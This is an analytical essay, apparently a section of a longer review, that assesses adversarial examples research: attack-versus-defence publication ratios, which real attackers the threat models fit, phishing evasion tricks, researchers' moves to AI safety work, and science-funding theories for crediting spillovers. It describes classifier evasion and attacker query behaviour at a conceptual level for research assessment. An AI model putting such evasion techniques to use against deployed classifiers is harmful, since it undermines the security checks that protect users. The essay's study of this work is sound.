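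Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, tried to measure the imbalance between attack and defence research across AI security, including privacy. The 16 survey papers examined cited 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 at security venues and 1.12 to 1 at AI venues. At CVPR, a leading vision conference, it was 4.64 to 1.

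That last figure is probably too high for the field as a whole. The 2021 survey found that 40% of the papers at vision venues dealt with defences, which leaves at most 1.5 attack papers for each defence paper. One of Zhang's 16 sources is a survey of black-box attacks that cites 34 attack papers for every defence paper, which may have skewed the count. Zhang wants conferences to reward defences more. That would help, but some of the difference will remain because it is harder to show that a defence works than that an attack does.

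In his 2019 slides, Carlini proposed measuring the field's success by what it had learned, ignoring how much robustness it had gained. Most of the defences he listed from 2016 to 2018 had failed, at least in part, but he credited four of the six groups with a lesson, for example about gradient masking or how adversarial examples transfer. He put only question marks next to 2019. A few months later he wrote that the thirteen defences had failed in the same way as earlier ones and held no deep new lesson. By his measure, then, the field was already learning less from this line of work.

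### Which attacker the rules describe

Gilmer and colleagues had a more basic objection. Many defence papers presented small perturbations as a security threat, and the team could not find an attacker who needed them. They sorted attackers by what each is free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A copy that nobody can tell from a given original | None found |
| An altered copy with the same content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
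| Anything that looks ordinary | A disguise for a banned person who has to pass cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The first row is the closest match to the standard rules. People who watch a pirated match don't mind if the picture is cropped, and a spammer can write a new message from scratch. Many papers mentioned a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car, but anyone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, and self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

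A norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it changes most of the pixel values and so counts as a large perturbation.

Some defences may even help an attacker who doesn't alter any images. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training raised the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on ordinary images from 4.8% to 12.7%. An attacker picking images at random would therefore need about 8 tries on average, down from 21.

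To test how far robustness extended beyond the permitted changes to an image, the team attacked the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within those limits. When they changed only the background of each image, by any amount, and left the digit readable, the classifier got every image wrong. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled it, typically after six tries.

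Goodfellow objected to the argument about ordinary errors. An attacker cares less about how many errors a classifier makes than about how easy they are to find and repeat, and FGSM finds them in one step. He suggested choosing a classifier according to how often attackers are likely to turn up. If they supply a share q of the inputs, and the ordinary network gets none of those right, the adversarially trained network is more accurate overall when

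q × 45.8 > (1 − q) × 7.9.

The adversarially trained network has 45.8% accuracy under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues reported for it, and it gives up 7.9 points of clean accuracy. It is the better choice if more than about 15% of the inputs are attacks. Few systems are likely to face that many, though a single successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary error.

### What attackers and companies were doing

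Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom worked in industry, looked for gradient-based attacks in the records of a security company. Its software uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the software gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of them and picked out 100 that could have been adversarial examples.

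All 100 phishing pages seemed to rely on simple tricks. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name, blurred or cropped its logo, or left the logo out. One page misspelled "Password". Nothing suggested that anyone had computed a gradient, although the researchers admit they can't rule it out.

A more serious weakness is that the sample contains only pages that made the software unsure. A good adversarial example can make a classifier confidently wrong, so a page that did this would have passed as harmless and never reached the analysts. The study shows that simple tricks were common and sometimes worked, but it could easily have missed the attacks it was meant to find.

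Attackers often face bigger obstacles than the classifier. At Facebook, a spammer had to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and unusual activity before a classifier examined the content. A spammer whose post disappeared usually could not tell which check had caught it, and the repeated queries that many attacks need would have looked like automation.

All 31 evasion defences in IBM's robustness toolbox either change the model or filter its inputs. Eykholt and colleagues argue that defenders should also watch for the unusual queries an attacker makes while preparing an attack, although the standard threat model doesn't count such monitoring as a defence.

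Companies showed little concern about adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise five studies from 2020 to 2022:

- Most of 28 companies did not know how to respond to questions about attacks on machine learning, and they worried mainly about poisoned training data.
- Many developers said they had never thought about securing their models.
- Among mobile apps that used machine learning, 41% did nothing to protect the model.
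- Most of the developers in one set of interviews did not understand the subject well enough to secure a working system.
- When researchers asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, the general response was "Why do so?"

*Ares* (2022) quotes another reaction from industry, that the whole subject "looks futuristic". The head of AI at the security company Sophos, in a more considered answer, saw no point in giving adversarial examples priority because plenty of simpler attacks already got past detection. Many of the people who gave these answers knew little about the danger, so their answers don't show that it was imaginary. The answers also predate the wide use of language models.

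### The case for a toy problem

Defenders of the research mostly accept that its rules do not describe real crime. Carlini said in his talk that nobody is going to make a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole, but that the mistake points to something fundamental about machine learning. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019) also separates research problems from real threats, and adds that experts usually know the difference while journalists and policymakers often miss it. Carlini and colleagues wrote in their 2019 guide that robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy does not.

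Rando and colleagues call resistance to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient for robustness. An attacker who may make any change that preserves the content can also make tiny ones. The group also values the small-perturbation problem because it let researchers compare methods numerically. If the field can't solve a small problem with clear rules, they see little hope of solving the vaguer problems of language models.

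This is a good defence of the problem as a test but a weaker defence of the solutions, because partly meeting a necessary condition need not bring anyone closer to the full goal. The digit classifier did well within its perturbation budget but failed completely when the background changed. A system may also be secure without a robust classifier if its other checks are good enough.

The reply also doesn't defend the papers that promised security benefits. Gilmer and colleagues quote one that called small perturbations a "major security concern in real-world applications", but they exempt work with scientific aims from their criticism, which includes much of the research on features and human vision. Rando and colleagues now similarly want each paper to say whether it studies a real vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding, and they want reviewers to judge it accordingly.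 If papers had stated their aims this way from the start, much of the argument would have been unnecessary.

A similar dispute arose in AI safety, where many papers on small perturbations claimed to help with alignment. Sceptics replied that training against one kind of attack often gives little protection against another, and may remove only the errors researchers can see. On security, Eykholt and colleagues wrote that after ten years they saw no progress towards securing AI applications beyond additional training.

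### Where the people went

Some of the leading authors now work at AI companies. Carlini was at Google in 2020 and Google DeepMind in March 2025. The 2026 conference version of the paper by Rando and colleagues lists both Carlini and Javier Rando at Anthropic. Florian Tramèr stayed in universities, moving from Stanford to ETH Zurich.

Others took jobs with direct responsibility for safety. In 2023, OpenAI put Mądry in charge of its new Preparedness team, which assessed severe risks from its models. Zico Kolter, who helped develop randomised smoothing, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee. He and Matt Fredrikson, who had worked on explaining robust networks, also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Dan Hendrycks, who took part in the *Distill* discussion of non-robust features, co-founded the Center for AI Safety.

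These careers are weak evidence that the research influenced AI safety. The list is a few well-known names from a field with thousands of authors, and AI companies were hiring from every part of machine learning at the time. People this prominent might have reached similar positions from another subject. Job titles also don't show which ideas people use at work. A fair test would compare these researchers with equally successful ones from other fields, and nobody seems to have done that.

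Shared code is easier to trace. Anyone can check, for example, how much of JailbreakBench's leaderboard comes from RobustBench.

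## How to judge a research programme by its spillovers

Researchers never built the robust classifiers they wanted, but people in other fields now use much of what they found along the way. Governments and philosophers have long had to consider whether by-products can justify an effort like this, governments in deciding which sciences to pay for and philosophers in arguing about when a line of research deserves to continue. Their answers differ mainly in what they count in a programme's favour.

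### Light on neighbouring fields

US government spending on research and development rose from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, expected that this growth would have to stop and someone would then have to choose between fields. In *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963), he argued that specialists can judge only whether their field is ready for rapid progress and whether its people are good, but that whether it deserves support depends on what it does for technology, society and other sciences. On the last point, he thought the best field was the one that "contributes most heavily to and illuminates most brightly its neighboring scientific disciplines". He wanted people from those disciplines on every panel that judged a field, because specialists always recommend more money for their own.

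By this standard, vision scientists and privacy researchers should have a say in what adversarial examples research was worth. Weinberg thought a field deserved support when ignorance in it was holding back neighbouring fields, which is a stricter test than counting its by-products. He considered waiting for "fallout" from an unrelated field a "rather overrated" way to solve a technological problem.

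Weinberg also considered the resources a field used. In a passage that *Criteria for scientific choice I, II* quotes at length, he gave molecular biology an A+ for scientific merit and marked high-energy physics down for its remoteness from other sciences. The low marks bothered him only because high-energy physics used so many resources, above all brilliant people who could have done more for science and humanity elsewhere.

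Victor Weisskopf, then head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, objected in *Two Open Letters* (1964), his published exchange with Weinberg. He asked how research into the particles that make up all matter could be remote from the rest of science. He wrote that relativity also had little bearing on most scientists' work, yet would have justified even more effort than high-energy physics was getting. Weinberg answered that relativity had been cheap to discover. He preferred a comparison with quantum mechanics, because all of physical science had been stuck without a theory of the atom, though he was judging this "admittedly in retrospect".

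Both men expected almost nothing useful for technology from high-energy physics. Twenty-five years later, Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN.

Criteria like Weinberg's reached government. Bromley (2003), who had been science adviser to the first President Bush, reports that US administrations had used criteria in some form since at least 1980. In *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?*, he recommends scoring research from 1 to 10 on six questions and adding up the scores. One question is how far the research could affect other areas of science, but none is about how likely the researchers are to reach their goal.

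### New facts and solved problems

Philosophers of science have mostly judged programmes by what they achieve in their own field. Imre Lakatos, in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), described a programme as a core of assumptions that scientists protect, surrounded by others they can change when a prediction fails. A change is progressive if it also predicts something new and the prediction comes true. When Uranus departed from its calculated orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune. A programme degenerates when its changes only explain away failures after they happen.

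Adversarial examples research included both progressive and degenerating work. The Sabre team patched its defence after each successful attack, and each patch failed. The idea of non-robust features led Ilyas and colleagues to a surprising prediction, which their relabelling experiment confirmed. Lakatos's distinction is therefore more useful for judging parts of the field than the whole. He also set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, because some recover. Scientists could stay with one as long as they were honest about its record.

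Larry Laudan, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), proposed judging a theory by the problems it solves, weighted by importance, minus the anomalies and conceptual difficulties it creates. On this account, failing to reach the main goal counts heavily against a programme, but other successes can outweigh it. Laudan also distinguished accepting a theory from working on it, because a theory with a low total may still be worth working on if its supporters are solving problems quickly.

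The difficulty is deciding what counts as a problem. Working out why weak attacks had made so many defences look strong was an achievement, but those defences had come from the same field. A field can raise its count of solved problems by creating problems and then solving them. Solutions that help outsiders are better evidence of progress, which is again Weinberg's point.

### Accidents and ambitious goals

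Useful accidents are the traditional argument for giving scientists a free hand. Yaqub (2018), in *Serendipity*, sorted them by whether the researchers had a definite problem in mind and what they ended up solving:

| Type | Problem in mind | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | Buchner wanted proteins from bacteria for immunisation and discovered that yeast extract without whole cells still ferments sugar |
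| Mertonian | Yes | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Goodyear had spent ten years trying to make rubber withstand heat when a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove |
| Bushian | No | An existing problem | Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands, which came from saccharin |
| Stephanian | No | A problem that came up later | Benedictus dropped a flask that cracked without scattering, and later heard about injuries from flying glass in car accidents |

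Virtual adversarial training fits the first row, since a method related to defence turned out to help networks learn from unlabelled images. But the classification can change with the starting date. Yaqub points out that someone who saw only the moment at the stove would put Goodyear in the third row. The classification of adversarial examples research can also depend on whether its history starts in 2004, with a practical fight against spam, or in 2013, with Szegedy and colleagues wondering what networks had learned.

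Two of the four types of serendipity come from research with a definite target, so Yaqub concludes that serendipity does not automatically justify untargeted research. By the same reasoning, the spillovers from adversarial examples research do not show that its goal was a mistake, or that researchers would have found more without one.

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman are much more suspicious of goals. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that the steps towards an ambitious goal seldom resemble it, so measuring progress towards the goal misleads people. Nobody developed vacuum tubes to build computers, for example. Their best-known experiment used simulated robots in a maze. When the program favoured robots that finished closer to the exit, it solved a hard maze in only 3 of 40 runs, because the routes that looked most direct were dead ends. When it favoured robots that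 finished somewhere new, it succeeded in 39. Stanley and Lehman advise researchers to pursue what is interesting and accumulate discoveries that could lead to others.

Robust accuracy did mislead people in this way, because gradient masking raised the reported score without bringing anyone closer to a robust classifier. But the fixed goal also made the mistake visible. Researchers had to make precise claims that others could refute, and the field's testing methods came out of those refutations. The maze also makes exploration look easier than it is in research. A simulated robot can try a new route with almost no effort, whereas a new research direction may take someone years.

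### What public research money buys elsewhere

Stories about vacuum tubes and saccharin are easy to collect. Dyèvre (2024) notes that many people regard the celebrated spillovers from government research as "cherry-picked examples" of money badly spent. Yaqub's database of 118 cases, drawn largely from the papers of the sociologist Robert Merton, has this weakness. He required only that each case be plausible. Since all of them are successes, they can't show how often research produces a useful accident.

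A better method is to start with the funding and trace its results in whatever field they appear. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) did this for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*. They couldn't just compare well-funded research areas with poorly funded ones, because the NIH may give more to areas that were already promising.

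They got around this by using the way the NIH awards grants. Committees score the applications, and each institute, which usually covers a disease or a part of the body, funds them in order of score until its money runs out. Applications just above the cut-off are about as good as those just below it. Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 applications on each side and assumed that half of any research area's applications in that group should succeed. Suppose an area has ten of them and seven get funded. It has received two more grants than expected, mostly by luck, and together they are worth about $3 million at the average grant size. The team could then see whether lucky areas led to more patents.

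An extra $10 million in government grants produced 2.7 more patents at private companies, or about one for every two or three grants. This is a net figure, so it accounts for companies that cut their own research when the government pays for something similar. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about zero to a little over five.

The team also split the patents by disease. The same $10 million led to 1.4 more patents for the disease the institute was responsible for and 2.2 more for other diseases. This suggests that more than half of the benefit fell outside the intended area, although the two figures are separate estimates and don't add up to 2.7. For example, a cancer institute may pay for a study of cell division in frog embryos that can also help people working on tissue regeneration.

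In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms. Some states add their own money when a local firm wins a federal grant, so similar firms can receive different amounts depending on where they are. Myers and Lanahan estimate that for every patent a grant recipient produced, spillovers led others to produce three more. About 60% of the spillovers stayed in the United States, and many were in technologies quite different from those the grants had targeted. Their method can detect spillovers without a documented link, such as one patent citing another.

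Counting only the recipients' patents would therefore miss three-quarters of the total. Lanahan says in the University of Oregon's *The Spillover Effect of R&D Funding* that most studies do this. The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, which uses an earlier version of the research, reports that including spillovers substantially lowers the cost per patent. Cohen et al. (2026) cite spillovers to other firms as a reason to see the energy grants as part of a national system of innovation.

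Estimates for whole economies are also favourable. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) gives a gross social return of 140% to 210% on public research outside defence. According to Martinez (2026), privately owned patents funded by the US government make up about 2% of all patents but account for roughly 20% of medium-term fluctuations in productivity and economic growth.

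Spillovers from public research are real and probably large. If more than half of the patents from ordinary medical grants fall outside the funded disease, we should expect any big research effort to produce a list of outside uses. Adversarial examples research would have to exceed that baseline to count as special. The comparison is rough, because one disease may be closer to another than image attacks are to privacy, and few of the ideas from adversarial examples research are patented.

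### Hindsight and inevitability

Carlini's list had more than 13,000 papers by 2025, and it would be strange if that much work had produced nothing useful. A fair comparison would set the field's spillovers per paper, or per year of work, against those of another field of similar size, but nobody seems to have made one.

Hindsight makes the comparison harder, because people trace and credit the origins of successful ideas, while no one traces the ideas that led nowhere. The grant studies avoid much of this problem because they include funding that produced nothing. A similar study of adversarial examples research could start with 200 papers drawn at random from 2016 to 2018. Vision scientists, privacy researchers and others would look for any use of each paper in their own fields, and report the papers for which they found none along with the rest.

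Even when a programme produces a real spillover, other researchers might soon have found the same result. Merton (1963) described how writers as varied as scientists, lawyers and Marxists had repeatedly noticed that several people often make the same discovery independently. If a second team is a year behind, the first team's contribution is getting the result a year sooner, which can be worth a lot but much less than the result itself.

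A funder could also pay for the result directly. In a second paper, from 1964, which *Criteria for scientific choice I, II* summarises, Weinberg argued that applied research should compete for money with every other way of reaching the same end. On that view, someone who wants better privacy tests should fund work on privacy tests rather than wait for them to emerge from research on adversarial examples. This is persuasive when the funder knows what to ask for, but less so for Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with relabelled photographs, because hardly anyone would have thought to commission it before years of work on why networks are fragile.

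### A simple account of credit

These objections fit into one formula:

net credit = sum over results of (value × share owed to the programme × chance it would not have come anyway) − value of the best alternative use of the effort.

Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented:

| Result | Value | Share owed to the programme | Chance it would not have come anyway | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
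| A | 10 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 5.60 |
| B | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| C | 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Total | 20 | | | 7.34 |

The programme deserves about 7.3 points, rather than the 20 an enthusiast would claim by listing the three results. It comes out about 2.3 ahead if the same people could have earned 5 points doing something else, but about 2.7 behind if they could have earned 10. In the second case the programme was a mistake, even though all three results are real and useful.

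Three-quarters of the credit comes from result A. This is probably typical, so a careful argument about one or two major results is worth more than a long list of minor ones. The sum also includes any partial progress towards the stated goal, such as the gains in robust accuracy from adversarial examples research.

An alternative programme should be judged in the same way, because it would also have had spillovers and some of its results would have come without it. Counting one programme's by-products but only the other's intended results would unfairly favour the first.

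The share of credit each contribution deserves is the least certain part. Azoulay and colleagues faced this problem when they estimated the dollar value of NIH funding. An approved drug has about eight patents on average. If each patent is essential and gets credit for the whole drug, $10 million of funding leads to $187.4 million in drug sales. If the eight patents split the credit equally, the figure for the same research and drugs is $23.4 million.

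It is also easy to discount a result twice for the same reason. Suppose result C's share and chance are both low because it had an obvious predecessor. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.2 then counts that predecessor against the programme twice, and the programme's credit for C should be closer to 1 than to 0.24. The share should reflect who contributed to the result as it happened, while the chance should reflect what would have happened without the programme. In practice, the two are hard to separate.

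### Two results with older sources

Adaptive testing, in which the attacker knows how a defence works, is perhaps the field's most widely used contribution to other fields. The principle dates back at least to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Image researchers therefore deserve almost no credit for the principle, but they do deserve credit for the tools that apply it to neural networks, such as BPDA and the list of signs that an attack has failed.

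Some other machine-learning researchers would have adopted the habit anyway. David Wagner was an experienced computer security researcher before he broke image defences, and Biggio's group was already attacking malware detectors in 2013. But Kerckhoffs's principle was already 130 years old by then, and most people who proposed defences ignored it for several more years. Aerni and colleagues were still finding weak privacy tests in 2024. An idea can be well known in one field and still need someone to bring it into another, often by embarrassing people in public.

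So the share is close to zero for the principle, high for the tools and somewhere in between for the habit. The total is hard to estimate because the habit, whose share is the vaguest, probably has the most value today. Many of the tools rely on gradients, which are much less useful against language models.

Superposition has a weaker claim to be a spillover. From about 2004, Emmanuel Candès, David Donoho, Terence Tao and others developed compressed sensing, a theory of how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when nearly all of the numbers are zero. A list of n numbers, of which k are not zero, takes roughly

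k · ln(n / k)

measurements, multiplied by a modest constant. With 2,000 possible features and ten of them present, that is 10 × ln(200), or about 53. A layer with 400 dimensions has room to spare, at least if whatever reads it can do the necessary calculation. Elhage and colleagues discussed this theory as a close relative of their own work.

"Toy Models of Superposition" mainly tries to explain why single units respond to several unrelated things, and adversarial examples are one application of its toy network. Without the decade of research on attacks and defences, it could have been nearly the same paper, minus the part on vulnerability. Szegedy and colleagues' early finding about mixtures of units doesn't weaken that conclusion much, because the finding didn't depend on adversarial examples.

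Adversarial examples research gave people who study superposition something to measure and, in adversarial training, a way to reduce superposition in toy networks. These contributions are useful, but they mostly help explain why networks are fragile, which is closer to the field's original purpose than to a spillover. The field seems to have contributed little to the concept of superposition itself, which probably would have been developed anyway.

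### What a funder could have known

All of this is easier to work out in 2026 than when the research was funded. In 2014, a funder could reasonably have expected the research to reveal something about what networks learn, because Szegedy and colleagues had started from that question. Earlier work on spam and malware also pointed to uses in security. Nobody could have planned for a leaderboard of language-model jailbreaks, because the models it tests did not exist yet. The early work hardly needs spillovers to justify it, though, because the problem was new and important, and as late as 2017 Mądry and colleagues thought a solution might be close.

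By 2020, after several rounds of re-evaluation, a funder had good reason to expect that the next defence with a weak evaluation would also fail and teach people little.

A funder making a decision like that in 2020 needed to know what the next few hundred papers would add, not the programme's total credit, because it could no longer affect the value of the earlier papers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first 1,000 papers contributed 6 of the 7.3 points and the next 9,000 contributed the other 1.3. The whole programme could then be well worth its cost even though most of the later papers were not. The real split is unknown, and it would not divide neatly by date, because some of the most useful work on testing and human vision came after 2020.

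The alternatives open to researchers also changed. Large language models did not exist in 2014, so a talented researcher who chose to work on image classifiers then was not neglecting their safety. By 2022 they did exist, and few people were working on making them safe. Weinberg's complaint that high-energy physics took people whom other fields needed more therefore applies far better to the last years of the defence papers than to the first.
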